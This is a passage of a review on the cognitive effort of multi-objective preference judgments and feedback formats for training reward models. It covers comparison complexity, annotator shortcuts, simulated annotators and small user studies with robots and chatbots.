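Oleg Larichev classified elementary judgements by how reliably people make them, and considered numerical weights too hard for people to set reliably. ZAPROS, a decision aid he developed with Helen Moshkovich, instead asks people to compare options that differ on two criteria and builds a ranking from their answers.

### Differences that pull in opposite directions

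A pair that differs on five attributes is still easy to judge if the same option is better on all five. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that the ease of a comparison depends on the ratio

|value of x − value of y| / distance between x and y

where the distance measures how much the options differ across their attributes. To illustrate with the drives, give speed and safety weights of 0.5 and let the distance be the sum of the weighted gaps. Drive B leads drive A by one point overall, but they are 1.5 weighted points apart on speed and 2.5 on safety, so the ratio is 1/4. A drive that is two points safer than another and equally fast also leads by one point, but its ratio is 1. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will pick the better drive 73% of the time in both cases. Shubatt and Yang's model predicts more mistakes when comparing A with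 B.

Researchers tested how trade-off complexity affects decisions, using large sets of choices between goods with several attributes, between lotteries and between delayed payments. When a question was repeated, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves at the highest level of complexity than at the lowest. Complexity also predicted slower answers, less confidence and more errors.

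The goods had *induced values*: the experimenters set what each attribute was worth. Participants could therefore find it hard to combine attributes even when they didn't have to decide how much each one mattered. This supports Drago and colleagues' view that comparing options under stated weights is demanding, although Shubatt and Yang did not test that format.

In Shubatt and Yang's model, trade-offs make choices between two options noisy without biasing them. Trade-offs do bias valuations, because people who find an option hard to compare with a list of prices tend to value it near the middle of the list. Collecting more answers can average out the noise in pairwise choices, but it can't remove the bias that the list creates.

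### Shortcuts

To weigh two options fully on three objectives, a person reads six scores, multiplies each by a weight, adds up both totals and compares them, which takes 17 steps. Ten objectives take 59. Deciding on one objective takes three steps, reading two scores and comparing them, however many objectives there are. Counting which option wins on more objectives takes an intermediate number of steps.

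In 1988, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson used computer simulations to count steps like these. Some shortcuts came close to the accuracy of full weighing with much less effort, though none did well in every situation. When time was short, several shortcuts were more accurate than full weighing cut off partway. Payne and his colleagues argued that people switch between strategies depending on how much effort each takes and how accurate it is, so a shortcut can be a sensible response to a hard question.

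Many people seem to ignore some attributes altogether. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, gave 1,432 Australians 21 choices between two health states, described by the same five attributes as in the Dutch experiment. Their statistical model sorted people into classes by which attributes appeared to influence their choices. It set the weights of ignored attributes to zero and gave everyone the same weights on the others. Across the four methods used to construct the pairs, only 22% to 28% of people appeared to use all five attributes when all five differed, compared with 28% to 54% when two were equal.

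With three of the four methods, overlap also raised the share of people who appeared to ignore every attribute. The method with the largest gain in full attention, from 25% to 54%, also had the largest rise in people who seemed to ignore everything, from 8.5% to 23%. One possible reason is that someone who looks only at pain has to guess whenever the options are equal on pain, so more of their answers look random.

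People who appeared to use all five attributes took a median of about 18 seconds per choice, compared with 9 seconds for those who appeared to use none. But 56% of those in the second group who answered a follow-up question said they had considered the whole description. Asking annotators whether they read everything is therefore a poor way to check that they did.

The model can also misclassify weak preference as inattention. Someone who reads the line about anxiety but cares little about it may be put in the same class as someone who skips it. Jiang and colleagues say their figures may therefore be upper limits.

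*Effect of level overlap and color coding on attribute non-attendance* comes from Jonker's team and reports dropout rates similar to those in their other paper, so it probably describes the same experiment. Participants used an average of two attributes in the hardest format, three with either overlap or colour, and four with both. Colour alone drew attention to more attributes without making choices more consistent.

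Colour can also encourage new shortcuts. In the interviews for *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, some people counted colours or skipped rows where the colours matched. Some also missed differences in how long a health state lasted, and said this may have been because that row had no colour. Counting dark squares is a simple rule that people can apply consistently, so some of the gain from shading in the Dutch experiment may have come from people thinking less about what each attribute meant.

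### When a model assumes weighted addition

If a tired person always picks the faster drive, a program that fits a weighted sum of attributes will put all the weight on speed and predict their answers perfectly. Those answers aren't enough to determine whether the person cares only about speed or would also consider safety and comfort if they had more time.

Weights can't always describe rules that switch between objectives. Suppose a person picks the safer drive unless the safety scores are within one point, in which case they pick the faster one. They never consider comfort. The table lists scores for speed, safety and comfort, in that order.

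| First drive | Second drive | Decided by | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5, 4 | 5, 6, 6 | Speed | First |
| 9, 4, 6 | 1, 6, 4 | Safety | Second |

No set of positive weights fits both answers. The first answer means that three points of speed outweigh one point of safety and two of comfort, so six points of speed must outweigh two of safety and four of comfort. In the second pair, the first drive is eight points faster, two points less safe and more comfortable, so any weights that fit the first answer would strongly favor it. A program that assumes weighted addition must treat at least one answer as an error. It may classify the person as unreliable, although they applied the same rule both times.

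Counting wins can even produce a cycle. Suppose three drives are scored on speed, safety and comfort, and their scores are (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2). The first beats the second on speed and safety, the second beats the third on speed and comfort, and the third beats the first on safety and comfort. Someone who carefully compares every objective and picks the drive with more wins will therefore fail a transitivity check.

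### Models that learn the shortcuts

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that learns how a person simplifies each attribute. An *editing rule* first transforms each value. It might turn the gap to a cyclist into "at least a metre" or "less than a metre". A fixed rule such as Bradley–Terry then combines the edited values.

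They derive this structure from a few conditions on how people choose. The order in which the options appear must not matter, and the chances of preferring x to y and y to z must determine the chance of preferring x to z. The effect of changing two attributes together must also follow from the effects of changing each one alone. With one further technical condition, the model takes the form

P(x preferred to y) = σ(sum over attributes of hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(yᵢ))

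where hᵢ is the editing rule for attribute i and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the total into a probability. Weighted addition is the special case in which each hᵢ multiplies the value by a fixed weight. A more flexible version lets one attribute change the editing rule for another.

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Fifteen people saw four attributes per patient, and 40 saw five. The researchers also simulated five decision-makers who used shortcuts that people had described in interviews. The table shows how often each type of model, trained separately for each person, predicted that person's unseen choices.

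| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted addition (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Smooth curve for each attribute | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For real people, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point more accurate than weighted addition, too little to show that it describes their thinking better. It did better on the simulated decision-makers, but they used the kind of rules that the model can represent. One of them gave patients a point for having dependents and a point for having waited more than six years, and the model recovered both thresholds.

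For one real participant, the model also suggested that whether a patient had any dependents mattered much more than how many, and that the years of life a transplant would add counted only when the patient had no dependents. The model predicted this person's choices with 78% accuracy, compared with 76% for weighted addition. The rules are plausible, but the person would have to confirm them.

The two-stage model still gives each option a single score, so it can't reproduce the cycle that comes from counting wins. Cousins and colleagues accept this because they want to describe the process a person would ideally follow, though they acknowledge that real choices sometimes differ. They also don't think an AI system should copy every shortcut people take. If someone decided on speed alone because they were tired, the developer could spot this in the learned rule and replace the rule with one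 the person endorses.

### From tables to texts and driving clips

In most of these experiments, people saw the level of each attribute in a table. Someone comparing two long chatbot answers has to find the factual errors before weighing them against clarity or tone. They may overlook an error, or not know the subject well enough to recognize it, even if they would have weighed it correctly. A developer therefore can't infer from the health experiments how many objectives people can judge in a text or a driving clip.

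Overlap is also harder to arrange outside a table. A driving simulator can produce two drives with the same gap to the cyclist and different journey times, but two unedited chatbot answers rarely match on accuracy while differing only in tone. A developer could edit one answer to create such a pair, or pick answers that earlier raters scored equally on accuracy. Colour coding also needs scores in advance, and errors in those scores could steer people toward the wrong answer.

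Grouping objectives could help when there are many. *The Fold-in, Fold-out Design for DCE Choice Tasks* describes a survey with 15 attributes of lung disease, arranged in groups such as breathing symptoms and mental problems. Each question "folds in" some groups, giving all the attributes in a group the same level so that people can read it as one item. It "folds out" other groups, giving each attribute its own level. For a car, a question might fold in comfort by rating braking, cornering and noise all "good". This design again requires the developer to control the levels.

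Asking people about only some of the objectives, as in annotation projects that give each person three of six criteria, doesn't hold the others equal. A hypothetical health state has only the attributes in its description, but a chatbot answer still has a tone and length when the form leaves them out. An annotator asked only about accuracy may still prefer the friendlier answer.

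## Simulations with artificial annotators

A simulated annotator is a program that is given the true score of every option on every objective and answers each query by applying a rule to those scores. Tone doesn't affect its answers about accuracy, as it can with people. Researchers can collect thousands of its answers in seconds, train a reward model on them and check the learned scores against the true ones. They can't run that check with people, because people's true scores are unknown.

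The designer of an artificial annotator has to assume how much effort its judgments take and what mistakes it makes. Its judgments don't get worse with fatigue, or with ten objectives instead of two, unless someone writes a rule that makes them worse. So a simulation can show how much a reward model would learn from a format if people used it as assumed, but not whether they would use it that way. Researchers have had little besides simulated data to train on for the answer "incomparable". In December 2025, Bianconi knew of no public preference dataset in any field that contained it.

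### Learning from four answers

Bianconi compared three models of the annotator. Model A measures conflict by the standard deviation of the differences, as MOBT does. Model B scores every mixed pattern of "better" and "worse". There are two such patterns for two objectives but 1,022 for ten, so this model needs far more computation. Model C gives "incomparable" a constant score, which keeps the loss convex but makes the model equivalent to Bradley–Terry with ties.

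In a first test, each model in turn acted as the annotator, labelling 5,000 pairs of random options with two objectives. Each model was then trained on 4,000 of those labels. The table shows how far the learned answer probabilities were from the true ones (the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they match).

| Model that learned | Answers from A | Answers from B | Answers from C |
|---|---|---|---|
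| A | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.033 |
| B | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.079 | 0.135 | 0.003 |

Models A and B learned from each other's answers almost as well as from their own. Model C failed on both, because it drifted toward the same weight for every objective. The convexity proof predicts this trade-off.

The main experiment used a grid of 25 squares. An agent earned points in the bottom-right corner and lost them in the lower rows and next to obstacles, so there were three objectives. Bianconi generated 300 routes by random movement and had the artificial annotator label all 44,850 pairs. A person would need 37 to 62 hours to label them at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues reported.

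With all those labels, Models A and B predicted answers with F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.90. (F1 is 1 when every prediction is right, and it penalises both false alarms and misses.) A Bradley–Terry model that split ties and dropped incomparable pairs learned a single set of scores close to the average of the objectives. Model B did much worse with fewer labels:

| Labelled pairs | F1 score, Model B |
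|---|---|
| 500 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 0.61 |
| 5,000 | 0.68 |
| 44,850 | 0.90 |

Bianconi judged that the learned objectives began to resemble the true ones at a few thousand pairs. The objective about rows was the hardest to recover, perhaps because it takes five values on the grid while each of the others takes two.

Getting stuck at a poor solution was a minor problem here. Ten fits of Model B from different starting points ended with losses within 0.6% of each other, and Model A's losses were even closer. Bianconi suggests that the loss behaves almost like a convex function when only a small share of pairs are incomparable, so the starting point may matter more with more objectives. The training method mattered more. Mini-batch gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, was about ten times faster, but it lowered the F1 scores to 0.69 for Model A and 0.76 for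 Model B.

Model A predicted the labels slightly better than Model B but separated the three objectives less cleanly. Bianconi suspected that an uneven loss was the cause. The rotation problem that Drago and colleagues later identified may be another cause, since it also affects Model A.

Drago and colleagues illustrate the rotation in a similar grid, with 5,000 comparisons in each of ten runs. With two objectives, the program recovered the reward for reaching the target almost exactly and the preference for higher rows up to a constant. With three objectives, part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the other two objectives, and the learned "top row" objective included a reward at the target. The learner was given the annotator's true sensitivity to conflict, γ, so uncertainty about γ can't explain these errors.

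That annotator was quite noisy. It used the same settings as the earlier table of MOBT's predictions, so it would call two identical routes "equally good" only 48% of the time. But its noise had exactly the form the learner assumed. Drago and colleagues leave irrational annotators, and annotators who follow a different model, to future work.

### Annotators that make mistakes

Bianconi tested two kinds of faulty annotators. One draws each answer at random from Model B's probabilities, so it sometimes gives an unlikely answer. The other always gives the most likely answer. In both cases, the program then replaces a fixed share of the answers with randomly chosen wrong ones.

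| Share of answers replaced | F1, answers drawn at random | F1, most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.64 | not tested |

In the middle column, one wrong answer in a thousand can hardly explain the drop in score from 0.90 to 0.74, especially as the score was higher with ten times as many errors. Something else probably differed between the runs. The right-hand column is more orderly and suggests that the method tolerates a random error rate of 1% well but 10% badly.

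The annotator that always gave the most likely answer was more predictable, but the program learned less about the objectives from it. Even with only 0.1% of answers replaced, the learned objective about rows was very noisy, whereas the program still captured it well from the annotator that drew its answers at random. Bianconi points to a mismatch between the predictable annotator and the learner's model. A Bradley–Terry type of model infers how close two options are partly from how often the answers vary, so if an annotator prefers B to A every time, the program can't distinguish a narrow lead from a wide one. High reliability can therefore give a reward model too little information about the size of differences, although nobody would want annotators to add noise on purpose.

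In both versions, the added mistakes are spread evenly across all pairs, so the annotator is as likely to misjudge drive A against drive C, where A dominates, as A against B, where speed and safety conflict. But Shubatt and Yang reported that people contradicted themselves more often when a choice involved a harder trade-off. If people also make the most mistakes on conflicting pairs, their errors will be concentrated in the pairs that most need the "incomparable" label, and an overall error rate of 10% could do more harm than we would expect from the table. The experiment also didn't compare the two formats with a lower error rate for forced choice, which is the comparison a developer would need.

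### Answers under stated weights

The method of Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) avoids the rotation problem by stating the weights in each question. It trains one reward model with a score for each objective. For every answer, the program multiplies the scores by the question's weights, adds them up and applies the Bradley–Terry formula.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as assuming a single consistent teacher (the paper's term for the annotator) whose preferences are valid under any weights. A program meets that assumption easily. In the earlier example of drives A and B, B wins by 6.6 to 6.4 if speed has a weight of 0.60, and A wins by the same margin at 0.65. An artificial teacher gets both right every time, but a person would struggle to feel any difference between the two questions, so the artificial teacher's perfect answers are no evidence that people find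 stated weights easy to use.

Adikari and colleagues take a different route and keep the feedback from each teacher separate. Their method has three stages:

1. The agent explores without any reward, to collect varied behaviour.
2. Each teacher compares pairs of clips, and the program trains one reward model per teacher on that teacher's answers alone.
3. The program trains a set of policies that weight the teachers differently, then returns to stage 2 for more answers.

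They argue for this mainly on grounds of expertise. Ordinary operators can tell whether a robot has grasped an object, but it takes an expert to judge whether the grip is stable. That is a reason to expect better answers from each person. Separate teachers may also find the job easier, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

Each teacher in this system can combine several objectives. In the task with a running "cheetah" robot, one artificial teacher puts 60% of the weight on speed and 40% on saving effort, and another reverses those weights. The main experiments also borrow the idea of stated weights, drawing them at random for each query from around the teacher's own. The artificial teacher adds up the objectives exactly under these slightly shifted weights, much like the 0.60 and 0.65 above. The method still learned good compromises with an ordinary reward model without stated weights,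 which is closer to what people could manage.

Adikari and colleagues compared the two approaches by checking how well the learned rewards ranked individual moments in the same order as the teachers' true rewards:

| Simulated task | One model per teacher | Stated-weights model |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Running cheetah robot | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Robot arm closing a drawer | 0.52 | 0.23 |

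Mu, Luan and Jia designed their method for one teacher, but the comparison pooled answers from two teachers who disagreed, so the table isn't a fair test of stated weights as a format. It mainly shows the harm from mixing conflicting answers, the same problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues found in the combined chatbot data.

The method also worked with three and four teachers on the cheetah task. But that task has only two underlying quantities, forward speed and control effort, so the additional teachers just weighted them differently. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people could judge four distinct objectives.

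### From scripted teachers to two people

Adikari and colleagues flipped up to 15% of the answers at random, and performance on the cheetah task remained reasonable. For two evenly matched options, an answer with a 15% chance of error carries about 0.39 bits instead of one, so a developer would in principle need about 2.6 times as many answers for the same information. The standard experiment used 3,900 queries per teacher. As few as 260 were enough for adequate policies, although more queries gave better and faster results.

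They also ran a trial with two human teachers, both authors of the paper. One had instructions to favour fast running and the other to favour calm, low-effort movement. Each answered 200 queries over eight sessions by choosing the better of two short videos, marking them as equal or skipping the pair as incomparable. This took each teacher less than 30 minutes, or under nine seconds per query. At nine seconds per query, the standard 3,900 queries would take a person almost ten hours.

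The agent trained on one teacher's answers took long, bounding strides, and the agent trained on the other's moved in a low crouch. Training on both teachers' answers produced a set of policies, including one that the researchers judged to balance the two gaits. This shows that the method can work with real people's answers, which is all that Adikari and colleagues claim. The teachers knew the task, and each had one simple instruction. No group gave overall verdicts on the same clips, so we can't tell from this half hour of feedback whether splitting up the objectives made the work lighter.

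### Explanations and easier pairs

Some designers keep the overall verdict and ask for something extra. Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, let annotators mark the moments in both clips that mattered for their preference. The reward model produces its own version of these marks, by measuring how much its predicted reward would change if the situation or action at each moment changed slightly. Training then minimises

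total loss = preference loss + α₁ × annotation loss + α₂ × structural loss

The annotation loss grows when the model is sensitive to moments other than those the annotator marked. The structural loss penalizes the model for relying on many moments, since most human explanations mention only a few. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much each loss counts.

An artificial annotator supplied both the preferences and the marks for three simulated robots, with a budget of 700 comparisons. Karalus reports that the marks could speed up learning. He chose to mark whole moments rather than individual sensor readings because choosing among so many readings would greatly increase the mental load on people. This reasoning is sensible, but the artificial annotator couldn't test it.

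The marks also leave some ambiguity in credit assignment. If the car brakes hard as it passes the cyclist, that moment matters for both safety and comfort, and a mark there doesn't separate them. A person who also has to find the moment in each clip gives more information per comparison but will probably answer fewer comparisons per hour, and a fixed budget of 700 comparisons doesn't account for that difference in time.

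Distinguishability queries, proposed in 2025, aim to make judging easier. They show a person two pairs of clips and ask which pair is easier to judge. The person then gives a preference only for that pair. People usually find a large difference easier to judge than a small one, so the choice of pair helps the program learn the strength of preferences as well as their direction. Skipping the harder pair is expected to reduce the load, but the person has to look at four clips to give one preference.

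Conflict between objectives can also make this format misleading. With equal weights, drive B beats drive A by one point overall, but each is much better than the other on a different objective. A copy of drive C that is one point safer beats C by only half a point, yet almost anyone would find that pair easier to compare. A program that treats ease as strength of preference would wrongly conclude that the copy's lead over C is larger than B's lead over A. A simulation couldn't reveal this error if its artificial annotator computed ease from the difference in total score, because it would rate the comparison between A and B as easier.

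### How the price of an answer decides the winner

These formats take different amounts of work, so counting queries isn't a fair way to compare them. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) quantify the work in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*. Their method, Active-MoSH, helps a person choose among options on the Pareto front. One example is brachytherapy, in which doctors place a source of radiation inside the body, close to a tumour. A doctor might want the dose to cover more than 95% of the tumour (a soft bound) and refuse any plan that covers less than 90% (a hard bound), with similar bounds on the dose to the bladder.

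In each round, the program shows a few plans and the doctor changes one bound. The program treats this change as a ranking of the plans, with those closest to the new bound at the top, and updates its estimates of the bounds and objective weights. Chen and colleagues aim to keep cognitive load down by showing only a small set of plans and limiting each round to one change.

To compare formats, they measure effort in *interaction units*. Choosing between two options counts as one unit, answering one of their own queries as two, and ranking k items as k. Ranking five items therefore takes five units and produces ten ordered pairs, or two per unit, which makes ranking look twice as efficient as choosing between two options.

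But the effort of ranking may grow faster than the number of items, because the annotator has to place each new item among the others. Suppose instead that ranking k items takes k × log₂k units of effort, roughly how the number of comparisons grows when a computer sorts a list. Ranking five items then takes 11.6 units and yields only 0.86 ordered pairs per unit.

| Format | Assumed price, units | Ordered pairs | Pairs per unit | Bits per unit, at most |
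|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking five items, price k | 5 | 10 | 2 | 1.38 |
| Ranking five items, price k × log₂k | 11.6 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

The last column corrects for overlap between comparisons. If a person ranks B above A and A above C, B must rank above C, so that third comparison adds no information. Five items have 120 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 6.9 bits, about as much as seven well-chosen plain comparisons. Ranking is therefore the better format only if it takes less effort than seven comparisons. A simulation can't show whether it does, because the simulated annotator sorts five items as easily as two.

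The choice to count a bound change as two units matters just as much. If the program shows five plans and infers a full ranking from one change, it gets ten ordered pairs for two units, or five per unit. But the doctor may never have compared most of those plans. A doctor who relaxes the limit on tumour coverage might be interested in the plans near the new limit, as the program assumes, or might just want to see what else is possible.

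### Errors that depend on the format

The time each format takes is only half of the trade-off, because a format can also change how often people answer wrongly. A useful simulation would need a time and an error rate for each format, and both would have to vary with the number of objectives.

Suppose an overall verdict on a pair with three objectives takes 5 seconds, and people get it wrong 10% of the time. Giving a separate verdict on each objective takes 12 seconds in total. These times and the error rates are invented. The table shows the information per minute for evenly matched options with independent objectives.

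| Format | Error rate per verdict | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 10% | 6.4 |
| Three separate verdicts | 10% | 8.0 |
| Three separate verdicts | 20% | 4.2 |

The two formats break even when the error rate for separate verdicts is about 14%. So a difference of four percentage points, well within the range that designers set by hand, reverses the result. (The bits aren't fully interchangeable either, since an overall verdict gives information only about the total.)

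Researchers could estimate these numbers from human annotators by randomly assigning them to formats, varying the number of objectives, and including pairs with a known right answer, either because one option dominates or because the experimenter has fixed the value of each objective. Repeating some pairs later would show how often people contradict themselves. Researchers could already use the Dutch health survey to set a simulated annotator's noise, since it measured consistency when options differed in two attributes and in five, but results from tables of health states may not carry over to videos.

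The simulation would also need to include systematic errors. Random flips mostly don't change the estimated balance between speed and safety. But if a tired annotator decides one pair in five on speed alone, those answers all bias the estimate toward speed, and collecting more of them only reduces the uncertainty around the wrong weights.

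## User studies that compare feedback formats

Simulating a tired annotator realistically requires measurements of how tired people behave. In user studies, each person tries two or more formats, or separate groups try one each, while researchers record time, workload or the quality of what a program learns. The studies are small, with 10 to 50 people each, and most involve robots.

### Ranking job offers and traffic plans

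Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, had 50 crowdworkers judge job offers by salary, days of working from home and length of probation. The workers spent one minute on each of three formats:

- In pairwise comparison, they chose between the best offer so far and a new one.
- In ranking, they inserted each new offer into an ordered list of the earlier ones.
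- In clustering, they picked a best offer and sorted the rest into a better and a worse group.

The workers read a description of an imaginary person's priorities and answered for that person instead of using their own preferences. This let the researchers calculate how good each offer was, and it also spared the workers from settling the trade-offs themselves.

Participants answered about 15 pairwise questions in one minute, and eight to ten questions in each of the other formats. Most found the effort acceptable in every format, though slightly more said ranking took too much effort. They most often felt that the program understood them when they compared pairs, but ranking was their most frequent first choice for a decision tool. Clustering was the least popular.

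Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then tried pairwise comparison and ranking on a harder problem, with 11 objectives covering delays and queue lengths. Zintgraf and colleagues simulated 256 ways of regulating traffic in a busy area and removed the dominated ones, so every comparison among the remaining 75 involved a conflict between objectives. Each expert continued until satisfied.

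| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Format used first | Pairs | Ranking |
| Pairs | 22 answers in 4:06 | 20 answers in 2:37 |
| Ranking | 8 answers in 1:43 | 12 answers in 6:14 |

Both experts preferred ranking and gave fewer answers with it. But each spent longer on whichever format came first, so the times are weak evidence for comparing the formats. The experts settled on the same plan when ranking but on different plans when comparing pairs. So at least one expert's plan depended on the format, and nobody knows which plan suited that expert better.

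### Three ways of counting effort

The minute that crowdworkers spent can make either pairwise comparisons or ranking look better, depending on whether we measure effort per answer, per unit of information, or in total to reach a given accuracy.

| Way of counting | Pairs | Ranking | Less effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 4 | 6 to 7.5 | Pairs |
| Seconds per bit, at best | 4 | 2.4 to 3.2 | Ranking |
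| Seconds to find an offer as good as eight answers gave | 32 | 48 to 60 | Pairs |

A pairwise answer gives at most one bit of information, and a minute of pairwise answers gives at most 15. In a minute of ranking, people complete eight to ten rounds, which put nine to eleven offers in order. If they make no errors, this gives about 18 bits for nine offers and about 25 for eleven, which have almost 40 million possible orders.

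The last row relies on Zintgraf and colleagues' finding that all three formats led to offers of similar value after the same number of answers. Pairwise answers took less time, so on average people reached offers of that value sooner with pairs. The extra information from ranking probably helped little because much of it concerned the order of the poorer offers. It might be more useful to a developer who needs accurate scores for every option, for example to train a reward model.

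In simulations with five objectives, ranking found better options than pairwise comparisons, especially when answers were noisy. But the simulated user re-ranked the whole list in every round with new random errors, so the program got repeated measurements of the old options. If a real person leaves the old order unchanged, the program doesn't get those repeated measurements.

Chen and colleagues had to assume how much effort each format takes when they counted effort in interaction units. The crowdworkers' times provide a measurement, at least for short lists of simple options, where one round of ranking took as long as 1.5 to 1.9 pairwise answers.

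### A questionnaire, exhaustive pairs and free language

Most later studies have kept the pairwise question and changed what goes with it. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) is an exception. Its participants, ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, watched videos of a kitchen robot fetching and placing objects, then gave their views on its speed, how often it should notify them and how much distance it should keep. Each participant used three feedback formats, in varying order.

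| Format | What people did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Free language | Commented on each phase of the task, by speech or text | 6 min 16 s |
| Exhaustive pairs | Compared configurations two at a time, up to 153 pairs | 30 min, for about 41 pairs |

Shankar and colleagues stopped the pairwise session at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Free language scored better than pairwise comparisons on every component of the NASA-TLX. It took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but participants rated it less mentally and physically demanding and thought they had done better at it. They rated its effort and frustration slightly higher on average, which the researchers attribute to one participant who had just finished the pairwise session. One person can shift the average of ten people that much, so it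 is unclear which of the two quicker formats is less demanding.

Much of the load in the pairwise condition came from the requirement to compare every pair. At about 44 seconds each, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. A set of 18 options has 153 pairs, so if they all came from one such set, a person could have found a favourite in 17 comparisons, or about 12 minutes, by always keeping the winner. That would be a much fairer comparison with free language, which still took only half as long.

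Shankar and colleagues chose to ask about every pair to allow for preferences that form cycles. Their example is someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but finds a fast, silent robot startling. A single ranking of the combinations can represent this person's preferences, with "fast and talkative" at the top and "fast and silent" at the bottom, so the example doesn't require comparing every pair.

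Language models turned the spoken and written comments into rules for the robot, and the participants mostly approved of their own rules. They could not compare these with rules from the other two formats, because the pairwise sessions ended too early. The study therefore measures effort per session, not the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. The result may also not apply to other annotators, for whom pressing a button 41 times is less tiring.

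### Separate verdicts and reasons

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much work it adds to judge each objective separately. They divided 36 crowdworkers into three groups of 12. Everyone judged 30 pairs of mushrooms with six features, such as smell and colour, using scoring rules that the researchers supplied. One group only chose the better mushroom, another also judged each feature, and the third did both and described in words which features mattered.

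The group that added only feature verdicts took longer than the group that made a plain choice, found it harder to describe their preferences, and were more frustrated. The group that also added a description showed none of these differences, although it had the most to do. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that describing the important features is more natural than judging all of them. But a few slow or impatient workers in a group of 12 could also have produced the contrast, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the effort was equal.

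Descriptions also gave the program more to learn from. When someone said that only smell mattered, the program assumed that their verdict would stay the same if any of the other five features were swapped between the two mushrooms. If all five differ, that assumption turns one answer into 32 training examples. An answer that names three relevant features gives eight examples, and one that names all six gives only the original. The third group's answers therefore produced the most accurate reward models, especially when few features mattered. But the assumption can be wrong, because a person who mentions only smell may also have needed a small advantage in colour, and swapping the colours would then change their verdict.

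The number of objectives that mattered varied, because the scoring rules used one, three or six features. But the researchers measured effort over the whole session, so the results can't show whether separate verdicts became more of a burden as that number grew.

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), ten students compared simulated drives on seven features, including speed and distance to other cars. Each student answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 that also asked which feature was most responsible for the choice. The program then trained one car on each set of answers. In 74% of their choices across ten new traffic situations, the students preferred the car trained with reasons.

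As in Karalus's simulation, the comparison doesn't account for the extra time it takes to give reasons. But the students didn't seem to mind the extra question, and on average gave 6.3 out of 7 to the statement that it helped them compare the drives.

A small pilot had a similar result. The estimated scale, λ in the choice formula, was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with reasons. For a difference in value of 0.5, that would raise the chance of picking the better drive from 69% to 94%. However, when the program asked for reasons, it also chose pairs that differed on very few features. In the Dutch health survey, such pairs made people more consistent without any request for reasons, so Basu and colleagues can't tell how much of the increase came from the reasons and how much from the choice of pairs.

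The students could skip questions when they were unsure. In the simulations that led to this rule, the simulated user could answer "I don't know" about the reason for a verdict but not about the verdict itself, and did so when all the features contributed about equally. Skipping improved what the program learned. But when the program also took likely skips into account in choosing its questions, the probability it assigned to the true weights unexpectedly fell from 0.016 to 0.003.

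### Telling people which objective to judge

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the program, rather than the person, picks out the important objective. Twelve people compared ways for a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. The arm had to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and a person. In half the conditions, each set of ten questions came with a note naming the objective the program was uncertain about. The researchers also varied whether the program started from misleading earlier estimates or discarded them.

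The note improved the reward that the program learned from ten answers, made the questions easier to answer, and lowered the NASA-TLX workload score. Discarding the misleading estimates also improved the learned reward but had no detectable effect on workload. Higher accuracy and lower effort for the same number of answers is a better result than richer formats usually produce.

In the program's model of the person, each objective's contribution has an attention factor β:

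P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁w₁δ₁ + β₂w₂δ₂)))

Suppose drive A scores 3 points higher than drive B on speed and 5 points lower on safety, and both weights are 0.5. If the person attends to both objectives, the sum is −1 and they choose A 27% of the time. If a note tells them to judge safety alone, β₁ is zero, the sum is −2.5 and they choose A 8% of the time. Their answer is more predictable, but it gives no information about speed or how they weigh it against safety.

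This is a separate judgment of one objective, and it has the same drawback. In simulations where the program was unsure about only one objective, notes helped for the first few questions but then made the learned reward worse, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that objective against the rest. Some participants noticed the problem. One didn't know how much to prioritise the named objective, and another liked balancing the objectives personally. Participants' rankings of the four conditions showed no significant preference for notes. The researchers also told the program which objective it had misjudged. A real system would have to work that out, and could direct people's attention to the wrong objective.

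Merker and colleagues also compared their participants with 12 people from an earlier study who had corrected a robot arm by hand. Average workload was 17.4 for comparisons with notes and 24.2 for corrections, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Without the physical component, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7. The groups were small, and these results provide little evidence of a difference in mental effort, although Metz and colleagues expected demonstrations to demand much more concentration than simpler feedback.

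### Sliders and "about equal"

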